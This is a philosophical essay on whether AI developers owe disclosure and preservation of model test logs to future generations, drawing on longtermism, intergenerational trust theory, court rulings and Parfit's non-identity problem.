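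The good of future lives can ground an undirected duty. On such a view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls impersonal, people should choose the outcome with more of what matters, whoever will be alive to enjoy it. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, often reason this way. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, mainly because so many people may live in it.

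This approach can give a developer a reason to disclose a risk of extinction, which the claims of future people cannot. If an engineered virus killed everyone in 2040, the woman's life and all the lives after it would be lost, and a longtermist counts that loss as a reason to prevent the catastrophe. If the developer's memo contained evidence about such a virus, the longtermist would want the company to disclose it at once to people who could still act on it.

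But for the longtermist, disclosure is only a means to better lives. If secrecy would do more good, because the evidence would help someone build the virus or would push competitors into a race, the developer should keep the evidence secret. Someone who thinks future people have a claim to disclosure can also accept secrecy in the case of the virus, but the longtermist does not have to think that the people left uninformed have lost anything they were entitled to.

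A less demanding approach is to consider what a decent person or company would do. *Future Rights and Present Virtue* discusses how to judge the Europeans who exploited North America's forests, most of which are now gone. Someone can call that exploitation greedy without deciding whether it violated the rights of anyone alive now. Similarly, someone can think it shabby of a company to shred evidence of its own mistakes, regardless of who might have read it. This approach does not require predicting how useful the evidence would be. However, it is vague about how long a decent company keeps its files, and it depends heavily on motive, since deleting old files under a routine policy seems quite different from deleting them to avoid embarrassment.

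Hubin offers a third basis. He thinks that people have duties of justice regarding future generations but do not owe these duties to them. He suggests that people speak loosely when they say they owe something to posterity, just as they do when they say they owe it to dead authors to read them charitably, which he takes to describe only a duty about how to read. To explain the duties, he adapts John Rawls's idea of a fair agreement among people who do not know their own place in society. These people know that they may have children and that parents tend to treat their children's well-being as part of their own, so they will agree to save something for the next generation.

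Hubin's duty requires each generation to provide mainly for its own children, and it would not exist if people did not care about their children. That might be enough for a developer's records if each generation kept them in order for the next. But while parents usually know what money, soil and schools their children need, they are less likely to know which test logs from 2027 their children would want.

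### Deleting the old logs

In the invented case, suppose it is 2030 and the developer has retired its 2027 model from its own service, although copies still run in some customers' systems. The company still has the full test logs, including those on the deleted log entry. Keeping them readable until 2085 would cost about £1 million. Nobody has asked to see them for two years, and the company's lawyers would be glad to have them deleted, because someone might one day use them in court. If the company deletes them, it matters in several ways whether it has broken a duty to the woman or an undirected duty.

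| | If the woman has a claim | If the duty is undirected |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the deletion wrong? | Her, and anyone else with the same claim | Nobody in particular, though the company still acts wrongly |
| Who may complain? | She may complain for herself, and others may speak up for her | Anyone may criticise the company, and she has no special standing |
| Does the company owe an apology or compensation? | Yes, to her, if it still exists | Not to her, though it may deserve blame or a fine |
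| Can larger benefits elsewhere justify the deletion? | Not merely because they are larger | Yes, if the duty rests on the good of future lives; less clearly if it rests on decency |
| Does the duty lapse if the logs would probably help nobody? | Probably on Raz's version of the interest theory, but not necessarily on Kramer's | When the cost exceeds the expected good, or, on the decency version, when the company has an honest reason to delete them |

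The difference over larger benefits matters if a manager suggests spending the £1 million instead on tests of the company's current models that would protect more people than the old logs ever could. If the duty rests only on the good of future lives, she is right, and the company should delete the logs and pay for the tests. If the woman has a claim, the proposal looks more like using the staff's wages for a good cause. The cause may do more good with the money than the staff would have, but the money was due to them. A claim can still give way to something urgent, as a promise does when a child has to go to hospital, but not merely because the money could be used more efficiently.

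However, an undirected duty is not always weaker than a directed one. Because it can count everyone who may ever live, it can justify great sacrifices to prevent a disaster that would affect very many of them. It is weakest when the benefit is small or unlikely, as it often will be with old logs.

Whether the duty to keep the logs lapses depends partly on how likely they are to be useful. Suppose they have a one in a thousand chance of being used to help engineers prevent an accident that would cost £500 million. The expected benefit is £500,000, half the £1 million cost of keeping them. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected benefit is £5 million and the company should keep them. The company would make the estimate itself, knowing which answer its lawyers prefer, and nobody in 2030 can tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

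A claim does not depend on that sum in the same way, but it is uncertain for another reason. Nobody can hold the claim until she is born, and if the danger is over by then, perhaps nobody ever will. In 2030 the company therefore cannot know whether deleting the logs will wrong anyone. That uncertainty does little to excuse the deletion. A landowner who leaves a man-trap in his field does not know whether a child will ever walk there either, and if none does, he has avoided harming one only by luck.

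One practical advantage of an undirected duty is that people can complain about a breach as soon as it happens. An employee who learns in 2030 that the logs were deleted can object in her own name, rather than on behalf of someone who will not be born for thirty years. The law can also enforce duties that nobody in particular has a claim to. Sreenivasan mentions the duty to pay tax, which governments enforce even though it is not obvious who, if anyone, holds the matching right. But tax offices employ people to notice when someone has not paid. An undirected duty does not make it anyone's job to ask for the logs, and in 2030 the people most likely to notice that they were gone would be the developer's own staff.

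## The view that living people should receive the disclosure in trust for later ones

One view is that a developer owes its disclosure to living people, such as regulators or national archivists, who must then look after it for later generations. If the developer deletes its logs in 2030, someone alive at the time needs to be responsible for objecting, and this view gives these people that responsibility. Because they already exist, they can ask for the logs and go to court to get them.

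An ordinary trust can work this way. Suppose a girl of six inherits a house, which her uncle holds in trust for her and lets to a tenant. The tenant owes the rent to the uncle, who owes the girl a duty to collect it and use it for her benefit. He may not waive the rent as a favour to a friend. In the AI case, the developer corresponds to the tenant, the regulator to the uncle, and the woman born in 2060 to the girl, except that the girl already exists.

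### Generations as trustees

The best-known account of a trust between generations comes from Edith Brown Weiss, a professor of international law at Georgetown University. *The Planetary Trust* (1984) argued that the human species holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all generations, an idea she developed in her 1989 book, *In Fairness to Future Generations*. In her account, each generation is both a beneficiary, because it may use what earlier generations left, and a trustee, because it must pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it.

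Brown Weiss reaches this conclusion by imagining a generation that does not know when in history it will live. Such a generation, she explains in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008), would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as every other generation does. She derives three duties from this. Each generation must conserve options, meaning resources diverse enough for later people to pursue their own values. It must also conserve the quality of the environment and fair access to what it inherited.

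Bustami, whose dissertation examines the theory, explains that Brown Weiss took charitable trusts as her model. A private trust normally needs definite beneficiaries and cannot last for ever, but a charitable trust has neither restriction. A lifeboat charity, for example, does not need to know whom it will rescue in 2085. There may be no particular person who can complain if the trustees misuse the money, so the Attorney General, a government's chief lawyer, normally enforces the trust.

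The charitable model therefore works even if future people have no claims, because the trustees' duty can be undirected. Brown Weiss, however, worries that if the living have only obligations, they may treat looking after future people as generosity. In *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* (1997), she argues that future generations have rights as a class and that their members acquire individual rights once they are alive. Herstein's doubt about whether people who merely live at the same time can hold rights as a group applies here too, but one can accept the trust without accepting group rights.

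### What the living would have to pass on

Brown Weiss wrote mostly about the environment, but she counts knowledge among the things worth conserving. In her climate paper, she recommends preserving what traditional peoples know about useful plants and harsh climates, along with knowledge of how earlier societies adapted to change. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, Brown Weiss (2024) proposed that the trust should explicitly cover threats from AI, biotechnology and weapons. Applying the trust to a company's test results goes beyond that proposal.

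The duty to conserve quality does not help much with that step. The developer of 2027 inherited no logs about its new model, so if it destroys the logs it has made, it leaves later people no worse off in that respect than it was. Brown Weiss also allows a generation to offset some damage by leaving more capital and knowledge, which might let a developer offer a useful invention in place of its logs.

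The duty to conserve options is more promising, because later engineers cannot choose to remove an old model they do not know about. The duty to conserve access also counts against a record that only the developer can open.

Bustami lists more specific duties in Brown Weiss's theory, including duties to avoid harming the environment, prevent disasters and compensate for damage. These suggest that anyone who passes on something dangerous must also pass on what the next person needs to know to manage it. If the uncle knows that the boiler in the house leaks carbon monoxide, he has to tell his niece when she takes over, even if the leak began before he became trustee. For the 2027 model, the equivalent would be a record of its known faults, how to recognise them and where copies are running.

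Trustees must also keep accounts, so that a beneficiary can find out later what they did with her property. This may be the best argument so far for keeping a decision rationale after the danger has passed. If a regulator let the 2027 model go on sale on behalf of people who would have to live with the results, it should be able to explain that choice to them, which it cannot do properly without the testers' memo. The argument applies most directly to the regulator, but it extends to the developer because the developer has the memo.

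Responsibility for a lost record depends on how it was lost. Brown Weiss borrows the standard of a prudent person looking after their own property. An archive that kept copies in three cities and lost them all in a war would not have failed in its duty, but one that kept its only copy on a hard drive in a damp basement would have. In her theory the state bears most of the duties, although they may extend to everyone alive. A developer that never hands over its logs is therefore answerable to the regulator, and the state is responsible if the regulator loses them. Enforcing the state's duty is difficult because the Attorney General is part of the same state.

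Existing law may also be unable to accommodate such a trust. In *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* (2014), Anstee-Wedderburn questions whether any existing legal form could cover the whole planet for an unlimited time. In 1997 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed making the UN Trusteeship Council a forum for looking after the global environment, but governments showed little interest in such ideas.

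Smaller trusts are possible. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* recounts that in 2014 the Supreme Court of India made mining in Goa conditional on a trust fund for future generations. A government could similarly make a developer pay for an archive before it releases a model.

### A chain of people who meet

A trust needs a series of trustees, and the chain argument explains why each of them should take on the job. The economist Richard Howarth gave a clear version of it in 1992. Applied to warnings, it runs roughly as follows:

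1. People alive today owe their children the chance of a decent life.
2. Those children will owe the same to their own children.
3. If people owe their children a decent life, they also owe them the means to meet their duties without giving that life up.
4. Protecting a child from a hidden danger requires knowing about it.
5. So people today owe their children knowledge of lasting dangers, partly so that the children can protect the generation after them.

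The same reasoning then applies to the next generation. Brown Weiss makes a related point, that future generations inherit the trust's obligations as they become the living generation.

This view does not require anyone in the chain of generations to owe anything to a person who does not exist, so even Earl, who denies that he owes an unborn granddaughter anything, could accept it. He would owe his daughter the means to look after the granddaughter. The view also explains why a company's silence matters, although a company has no children. If the developer conceals a fault in the water plant's software, it prevents parents from doing their duty to their own children.

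Over the period in the invented case, one handover is enough, because people born in 2027 could tell the woman about the model themselves. Over longer periods, the small risk that each handover fails adds up. If people hand a warning on every twenty-five years and each handover has a 90% chance of success, the warning has about a 66% chance of lasting a century but only about a 1.5% chance of lasting a thousand years. Even if each handover were 99% reliable, the chance of it lasting a thousand years would be about 67%. Separate copies would improve these odds, but a single chain suits an AI model that stays in use for decades better than a danger that lasts for millennia.

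The harder problem is who has wronged whom when one generation fails to pass on the warning. Suppose archivists destroy it in 2050, and an old copy of the model injures a man born in 2120. His parents did nothing wrong, because they had never heard of the danger. On the chain argument, the archivists wronged the generation after them by leaving it unable to warn anybody, but neither they nor the developer owed the injured man anything. The argument seems to leave out the person with the most obvious complaint.

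A defender could say that the archivists' failure is serious because the man was injured, even though they owed their duty to somebody else. That is coherent, but it's easier to believe that the archivists wronged him too. The chain explains how a warning should be passed on better than it explains why losing the warning matters.

### Guardians for people who cannot speak

Under the will theory, future people have no rights because they cannot control anyone's duties. A guardian might exercise that control for them, as guardians do for small children. Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued in a 1995 dissent, which Brown Weiss quotes in her reply to Barresi, that the court should act as a trustee of future people's rights. He compared this to a national court protecting the interests of an infant who cannot speak.

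In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed forty-two children to sue, on behalf of themselves and later generations, to stop the government from leasing rainforest to loggers. According to Brown Weiss, the government later cancelled sixty-five of the leases. The case shows that a court can hear a claim that living people bring for unborn ones, though the children were also defending their own interest in the forest.

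A guardian may normally waive a child's claim only for the child's benefit, and in many countries a court must approve the settlement of a child's injury claim. Suppose an AI developer offers a guardian of future people £1 million for AI safety research in return for permission to delete its logs. The guardian could accept only if later people would be better off overall. She could more easily agree to let the developer destroy instructions for making a virus, since later people would probably want them destroyed.

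A strict will theorist can reply that the guardian then holds the right, because she controls the duty. This seems wrong for an ordinary child, since the guardian is looking after powers that the child will take over when she grows up. The woman born in 2060 could take over in the same way, unless the guardian has already agreed to something irreversible. Appointing guardians therefore largely answers the will theorist's objection, but only if their power to waive the duty is narrow.

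Brown Weiss proposed ombudsmen, independent officials who would answer complaints, alert people to threats and make sure governments respected the planetary trust. Few actual guardians for future generations have had much power, and Anstee-Wedderburn finds that the national bodies have mostly been advisory. Israel set up the first commission for future generations in 2001, with broad powers to investigate and review legislation, but disbanded it in 2007.

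An official appointed to represent future people may not outlast the next change of government. In 2008, Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner who could review and propose laws, investigate complaints and speak for future people with considerable independence. In 2012, it replaced the office with a general commissioner for fundamental rights, who has a deputy responsible for future generations.

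The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has a stronger legal basis. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the Commissioner can review how public bodies take the long term into account. Those bodies must supply relevant information and take all reasonable steps to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, unless they have a good reason not to or decide on an alternative. The Commissioner can therefore make public bodies explain their decisions but cannot overrule them. For example, the Commissioner could ask a Welsh health board why it had bought the 2027 model, but could not make the developer hand over its logs.

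Campaigners sought an international equivalent at Rio+20, the 2012 United Nations conference on sustainable development. They proposed a High Commissioner for Future Generations who could investigate complaints and ask governments for public, reasoned replies. A draft of the final text promised to consider the idea further, but governments removed that promise. Anstee-Wedderburn concludes that such an office cannot compel anyone without legal rights behind it.

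### What courts and governments have accepted

Courts have gone further than the designers of these offices, though mostly on the environment. Rochfeld (2025) describes the German Constitutional Court's climate decision of March 2021 as a turning point. The judges struck down parts of a climate law because it left too much of the emissions cutting until after 2030. They held that the state's duty to protect life and health extends to future generations, but that unborn people do not yet have constitutional rights. The young people who brought the case won because the delay threatened their own future freedom.

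This ruling is close to the trust view because living claimants obtained it and it also protects people born later. By the same reasoning, a child alive in 2030 could object to the deletion of logs she might need in 2085. But the decision concerned what the state must do about emissions, and it gave nobody a right to information held by a company.

Environmental groups challenged the French law governing Cigéo, a planned repository for radioactive waste about 500 metres underground. In *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, held that when parliament permits serious and lasting environmental harm, it must not compromise later generations' ability to meet their own needs and must preserve their freedom of choice.

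The judges upheld the law, which requires the repository to remain reversible for at least a century so that later people can change the plan. The Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, then found that the project met the reversibility requirement and had sufficient protective measures. The first ruling binds parliament rather than companies, and it does not concern access to information. But later people can hardly choose whether to remove the waste if nobody tells them what is buried there, and the same is true of an old AI model in a power grid.

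In 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe to present and future generations over climate change. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing duties, not as a separate source of rights for the unborn. It also held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The opinion may affect companies through national law, but it does not require them to disclose anything.

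Two recent declarations are broader but weaker. In February 2023 a group of legal experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which treat future people as holders of human rights and address businesses as well as states. No government has to follow these principles. In September 2024 UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, a political commitment, as part of the Pact for the Future. Uricchio and Scagliola (2026), in *Governing the Rule Space*, see the declaration as part of a wider idea of a right to the future. Neither document gives anyone an enforceable right to see a company's test results.

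Some national rules do apply to companies. Uricchio and Scagliola note that Article 41 of the Italian constitution now requires businesses to respect the environment, partly in the interests of future generations. *For You Will Still Be Here Tomorrow*, an article on fairness between generations in the courts, suggests that awareness of other long-term risks may lead judges to apply such fairness outside environmental law. AI could plausibly be one of those risks, but so far this wider application is only a prediction.

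### Whether telling the living is enough

If a developer does its duty by telling living people, it is unclear why anyone needs to mention future people. Suppose that in 2027 the developer gives the regulator its full logs and the memo, and publishes whatever is safe to publish. It seems to have done everything the woman born in 2060 could reasonably ask, even though it owed those disclosures to people already alive. Paul Barresi, the legal scholar to whom Brown Weiss was replying, similarly argued that concern for future generations should rest on rights and duties among living individuals.

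Brown Weiss answers that his approach would appeal less outside the West, but that the two of them reach similar conclusions by different routes. Their conclusions can differ for disclosure, however. If the developer owes its logs to living people only for their own use, the regulator can throw the logs away when nobody alive needs them, but it has to keep them longer if it is also holding them for later people.

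A duty to a baby born in 2027 could already justify keeping a warning for about a century, so a duty to future people adds only the time after that. It also protects people who are born later but face the danger within that century, without requiring anyone to find a baby who shares their interests.

A record meant for later people would also need different contents. The regulator of 2027 knows what a simulated office is and can telephone the two testers if their memo is unclear. A reader in 2085 will have neither advantage, so the record has to explain the test. A developer writing only for present readers could delete passages too dangerous to publish, but one also writing for later readers should deposit them under seal and set a date for someone to review whether they are still dangerous.

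The difference is clearest when the recipients want to get rid of the record. Suppose in 2040 the regulator lacks storage and the developer fears lawsuits, so they agree to destroy the logs. If the developer owed the logs only to the regulator, the regulator could release the developer from that duty. Under a trust, the regulator could not do this for its own convenience, any more than the uncle could sign away his niece's house. Living children could not consent either, which again helps the objector for a while, but their claims will end when they die.

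The objection is therefore strong for dangers that end within a lifetime, but much weaker for those that last longer. In practice, the living recipients may also be the wrong people to trust. A regulator that approved the model has reasons to suppress a memo requesting a delay, and a group that used AI to seize power would have stronger reasons. It would be safer for the developer to give copies to several recipients who do not answer to one another.

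The three positions part on these questions:

- If a developer destroys evidence that only later people would have used, does it wrong those people, the living recipients who should have kept it for them, or nobody in particular?
- Can anyone alive release the developer from its duty, and if so, must the release benefit later people?
- Once a developer has given a full record to a responsible regulator, has it done its part even if the regulator later loses the record?
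- Does the duty end when keeping the evidence costs more than it is likely to be worth?
- After a danger has passed, can later people still ask for an account of it, or does the duty cover only what they need to protect themselves?

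## Whether the duty survives the fact that our choices decide who is born

People who think a developer owes something to a woman born in 2060 normally assume that the developer can make things worse for her. The non-identity problem casts doubt on this, because she might never have been born if the developer had acted differently. She may dislike the world she grew up in, but she can hardly complain that the developer should have given her a better one if someone else would have lived in it instead of her.

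### A leaking tank and an energy policy

Parfit explained the problem in 1983 with two stories about nuclear power. In one, the Nuclear Technician, a lazy technician fails to check a tank, which leaks two centuries later. Parfit assumes that the victims would have been born anyway, so the technician's laziness leaves them worse off.

In the other story, the Risky Policy, a community chooses between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, but one carries risks after that. The community chooses the risky one because it will make life somewhat more comfortable in the meantime. Two centuries later, a similar catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people. By then, the policy has also affected whom people married and when they had children.

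A person's identity depends on when her parents conceive her. If they had waited a month, a different egg and sperm would have produced her brother or sister instead. Melinda Roberts, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, thinks that even a split second's delay would very probably let a different sperm cell reach the egg. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, which Parfit says affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He thinks it plausible that after two centuries, nobody alive under one energy policy would have been born under the other. To support this, he asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if railways had never been invented.

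The victims of the Risky Policy therefore owe their existence to it. If their lives are well worth living despite the catastrophe, the policy was not worse for them than the alternative, under which they would never have lived. It was not worse for anyone else either. Some philosophers believe that an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone. On that view, the community did nothing wrong.

David Boonin accepts that conclusion. He suggests that the choice seems wrong only because, when people are badly off, somebody has usually made them worse off, and it is hard to keep in mind the unusual case where nobody has. Roberts answers that people who know the argument well and have this distinction clearly in mind still think such choices are wrong.

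Even someone who agrees with Boonin can object to many dangerous choices, because those choices usually also harm people whose existence did not depend on them. Roberts mentions David Heyd's example of a person who buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. The digging may have changed which child was conceived, so that child cannot complain, but a neighbour's child who steps on the glass can. Similarly, anyone already alive when a developer releases a dangerous model can complain about the release. This argument does not help people born later who face a danger that arises only after everyone alive at the release has died.

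### Releasing a system and losing a file

Parfit's contrast can be extended to AI, although he did not do this himself. Releasing a transformative AI system, one that changes daily life about as much as the railways did, resembles the Risky Policy because it would change where people work, how late they stay up and whom they meet. Failing to preserve a file about that system looks more like the technician's neglect. If the developer deletes its test logs in 2030, hardly anyone's life changes at the time. The model is already in use, people meet and marry much as they would have anyway, and the woman is probably still born in 2060. But in 2085 she drinks water from a treatment plant with a fault that the logs would have helped engineers find.

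If she complains about the release, it may be fair for the developer to answer that she should be grateful, since she would not exist without its model. That is a bad answer to a complaint about the logs, because the developer could have released the model and kept the logs, and she would still have existed to benefit from them. Likewise, the technician could hardly excuse himself by pointing out that nobody in the town would have been born if the power station had never opened.

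However, the two cases differ only in degree. A technician who stays to check the tank gets home later, and if he and his wife conceive a child that night, it will be a different child. That child will grow up and affect other people's lives. According to *Infinite utility* (2021), a paper about how utilitarians should rank futures that never end, it is plausible that any two futures eventually have no individuals in common. If so, Parfit's assumption that the technician's choice affects nobody's identity over two centuries is a simplification.

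The same is true of a sealed archive. It needs staff, and someone who takes a job there may move to a new town and marry someone she would not otherwise have met. It is unclear how quickly such effects would spread. If a split-second difference in timing is enough to change who is born, they might reach a great many families within a few decades.

But a record, unlike a release, has to be maintained every year. If an archivist destroys the logs in 2070, the woman is already ten and the loss cannot change who she is, so it can be worse for her in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a developer that says nothing in 2027 can still disclose the risk in 2061, and if it does not, it fails somebody who already exists. The non-identity problem therefore matters most for breaches that happen before she is conceived and that nobody can correct later, such as deleting the only copy of the logs in 2030.

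### Warnings that change who is born

A public warning is a harder case. Suppose that in 2027 the developer publishes the testers' memo, and the government responds by keeping the model out of workplaces and schools for ten years. People then live differently, and before long different children are born. If the developer keeps the memo secret instead, the woman born in 2060 cannot say that this was worse for her, because she would probably not have existed if the memo had been published. If everyone would have ignored the warning, she might well have existed anyway, but the warning would have done her little good.

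If a complaint requires someone to be worse off, then the more a warning would have changed how people lived, the harder it is for later people to complain that the developer suppressed it. A company that hid evidence strong enough to change national policy would be less open to complaint than one that hid a fault a few engineers could have quietly repaired. This odd result is a good reason to doubt that being worse off is the only test of a valid complaint.

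A warning that people read only when they need it largely avoids the difficulty. If the developer attaches a notice to the water plant's software for the engineers who will replace it in 2085, the notice has little effect on anybody's life until then. The woman is already twenty-five by that time, so the notice is unlikely to have affected whether she was born.

Parfit considered a similar choice between two medical programmes, each of which would prevent 1,000 children a year from being born with a certain disability. In one, doctors would test pregnant women and treat those with a condition that causes the disability. In the other, they would test women planning to conceive and warn those with a different condition to wait two months, until it had passed. If the government cancels the treatment, each child born with the disability as a result would otherwise have been born without it. If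 it cancels the warnings, the children born with the disability as a result would otherwise never have existed, because their parents would have waited and had different children. Parfit was inclined to judge the two programmes equally worthwhile.

In a real case of this kind, Evie Toombes sued a doctor in the English High Court over the advice he gave her mother before Evie was conceived. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of Note*, her mother would have delayed conceiving for some weeks to take more folic acid if the doctor had advised her properly. The judge at an earlier hearing accepted that a genetically different child would then have been born and would probably have been healthy. Evie still won her case in December 2021.

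The barristers' chambers 12KBW writes in *Claimant succeeds in negligence claim regarding pre-conception advice given to her mother* that the prospect of a different child "does not bar a claim". So the law can compensate someone for a failure to give advice even though she would not exist if the advice had been given. But the ruling depends on a statute about disabilities from birth. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, points out that the statute's requirements are narrow and that English law still excludes claims for "wrongful life". Roberts says that most courts have rejected such claims, in which a child sues over the negligence that led to her own birth. The case shows that a legal system can recognise a complaint like the woman's, but it doesn't establish whether she has a moral complaint.

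### One stone among many

Some philosophers doubt that a single policy decides who exists. In *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, Tremmel (2018) points out that bar opening hours, university places for women and dating apps also affect who has children with whom. Parfit compared the effects of a policy to ripples spreading across a pool. Tremmel pictures a pond into which people throw many stones at once, so that nobody could trace the pattern of ripples to any one stone. He argues that as the number of causes grows, the influence of each approaches zero.

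He illustrates this with a father who tells his daughter she cannot complain about the pollution from his car, because driving home got him there in time to conceive her. She replies that traffic jams, the cat he stopped to pet and a change in overtime law mattered just as much, and that none of this excuses the pollution.

The non-identity problem requires only that the woman would not have existed without the release of the AI model. Tremmel is right that it would be silly to call the release *the* cause of her existence, but her existence can depend on the release, the dating app and the cat all at once. Even if the daughter is right that her father has no excuse, she still has to explain how his driving was worse for her.

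Tremmel also accepts that a policy's effects build up over time. He takes a population of 80 million in which a policy changes how a quarter of the people have children, and calculates that after about 180 years no one alive would have been born without it. On the same assumptions, about 56% of people would still be unaffected after one thirty-year generation. The woman, born thirty-three years after the release, would then have a roughly even chance of having existed anyway. If split seconds matter as much as Roberts thinks, her chance is far lower.

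Roberts has a better argument from probability. Before the developer chooses, the chance that this woman will ever be born is tiny whether or not it releases the model. Suppose it is one in a trillion either way. Because the chances are equal and her life would go better in the world without the flawed model, the release made her prospects worse, judged at the moment of choice.

Her position is like holding a lottery ticket with the same odds as another but a smaller prize. It was the worse ticket before the draw, but once it has won, she has little reason to wish she had held the other, which would almost certainly have lost. Roberts's argument explains what was wrong with the developer's choice at the time, but it is less clear that the argument gives the woman a complaint in 2085. It works best against a developer that tries to excuse a small act, such as deleting its logs. The developer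 had no idea whether the deletion would make her birth more or less likely, so it cannot claim to have been doing her a favour.

### A wrong that is worse for nobody

Suppose the woman's existence does depend on the release. Parfit denies that wrongs require victims, and is inclined to think the objection to the Risky Policy is just as strong as the one to the technician's neglect. He later called this the No-Difference View, because on this view it makes no moral difference whether the same people would have existed either way.

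It is hard to explain why the objection should be as strong. A drunk driver who causes someone to lose a leg is to blame even if the injury later saves the victim from dying in a war, because the driver could not have known that it would. But a community that understands that its choices decide who is born knows that the Risky Policy will be worse for nobody. A surgeon who scars a patient's face to save her sight also knows that the operation will not be worse for her, and he does nothing wrong, so the community might seem equally innocent.

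Parfit thinks the answer depends on what else the community could have done. He imagines two fourteen-year-old girls who each have a child and give him a poor start in life. One could have waited and given a later child a better start. The other knows that she will soon be infertile, so her only alternative is to have no child. Their children fare equally badly, but only the girl who could have waited seems open to criticism. Parfit concludes that the objection must appeal to a principle that compares different people, on which an outcome is bad if the people in it fare worse than others who could have existed in their place. A developer that could test its model for another six months before releasing it is like the girl who could have waited.

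He admitted that this principle was unfamiliar and that he had no adequate reply to people who rejected it. He also worried that people who did not share his intuitions would take his argument as a reason to care less about the distant future. He said he would be "tempted to suppress the argument", although he thought that would be dishonest.

On the No-Difference View, the objection to an AI developer's dangerous release is as strong as it would be if the release didn't affect who is born, but the developer's duty isn't owed to anyone in particular. The woman can say that the company acted very badly, but not that it wronged her.

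### Harm as falling below a threshold

A different response is to change what counts as harm. People usually decide whether someone has suffered harm by comparing her with how she was before, or with how she would otherwise have been. Neither comparison works if she would otherwise not have existed. Lukas Meyer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends a notion of threshold harm instead. On this notion, an action harms a person only if it meets three conditions:

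- It causes her to come into existence below a level of well-being to which she is entitled, or causes or allows her to be below that level once she exists.
- She would not be in that state if the agent had not acted in a way that affected her at all.
- If the agent cannot avoid causing such harm, he has failed to keep it to a minimum.

None of these conditions requires that she would otherwise have been better off. Meyer suggests setting the threshold by basic needs, such as food. If the water plant's faulty software makes the woman seriously ill, she has suffered harm, even if she would not exist without the model.

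Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, discusses children who sue over burdens that result from their own creation. In her best-known example, which Roberts recounts, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift. If it hits you on the head, it has harmed you, even though you are richer overall. On this view, the release still harms the woman, even though she gained her life from it.

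A threshold alone misses some harms. If a thief steals a rich man's convertible, the thief harms him even though he stays far above any plausible threshold. Meyer therefore prefers to count an act as harm if it leaves a person below the threshold or makes her worse off than she would have been. He suggests that the objection to an act may be stronger when both are true, though he leaves this open. If it is, destroying a record that would have saved the woman from the bad water could be worse than releasing the model, other things being equal. Both acts leave her below the threshold, but only destroying the record also makes her worse off than she would have been. This conclusion would conflict with Parfit's No-Difference View.

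Critics also ask where the threshold lies and who decides. Disclosure is a further problem, because ignorance alone rarely puts anyone below a threshold based on basic needs. The woman could fall ill because logs about a fault in her water supply were missing, but not because she lacked logs about a model that engineers scrapped in 2040. To cover the second case, a defender would have to add that people are entitled to know what risks others took with their lives, and such knowledge is not obviously a basic need.

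Hanser's *Harming and Procreating* focuses on how a harm came about. On the account he considers, one person harms another by standing in an appropriate relation to a harm the other suffers. This can explain how the people who choose the Risky Policy harm those whom the radiation later reaches. Hanser asks whether this account also covers parents who conceive a disabled child when they could easily have conceived a different child. That case is less clear because the disability is there from the start. The case of a plant that poisons a grown woman is much more like the radiation case.

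### Wronging someone without harming her

If the developer can wrong the woman without harming her, it may not matter whether it harms her. Roberts describes an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saves the man's life, but the agent still violates his rights.

In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) applies this thought to the Risky Policy. He relies on contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Kumar describes a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The car hits nobody, but the driver has still wronged both parent and child by exposing them to a serious risk for no good reason.

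The parent and child already exist, whereas the Risky Policy determines who its victims will be. Kumar replies that risks always fall on people under some description. The risk of dying on a motorway, for instance, falls on anyone who drives on it, and calculating it does not require knowing the drivers' names. Similarly, people can consider the position of someone who will later live with a dangerous policy. Such a person has good reason to reject a principle that lets earlier people endanger her for small benefits to themselves. Whoever ends up in that position can then say that those earlier people wronged her.

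Parfit objected that a person who is glad to be alive would waive any right that her own creation had violated. Kumar answers that people can blame someone for a choice without wishing the choice had been different. The woman could be glad she exists and still resent the developer for caring so little about whoever would be living in 2085.

Other philosophers doubt that contractualism can show that the choice wrongs her in particular. Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, discusses Wilma, who cannot be bothered to take pills for two months before conceiving and so has a blind daughter, Pebbles, instead of a sighted son. Katz agrees that contractualism can condemn what Wilma did. But when Pebbles weighs her blindness against everything she enjoys in life, she could reasonably accept her mother's choice, so Wilma may have acted wrongly without wronging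 Pebbles.

Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, objects that the reasons that count in contractualism are those of actual people. She imagines two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better, but each treatment suits different patients. "Future patients" as a type do better if the health service chooses A, but a patient whom only B can help has no reason to object if it chooses B. Describing her as a "future patient" hides this. In the same way, "future people" as a type may have reason to object to the release of a dangerous model, while a woman who would never have been born without the release does not.

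Katz and Martin make it hard to say that the release wronged her, but their objections are much weaker against a complaint about the record. If the woman would have existed whether or not the developer kept its logs, she can object as herself and not merely as an example of a type. She has good reason to reject a principle that lets companies destroy evidence of dangers they have created. If deleting the logs exposed her to a serious risk without good reason, the developer wronged her even if the water plant never fails, just as the driver wronged the child on the bicycle.

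The table applies the three answers to a developer that breaks a duty before the woman is conceived.

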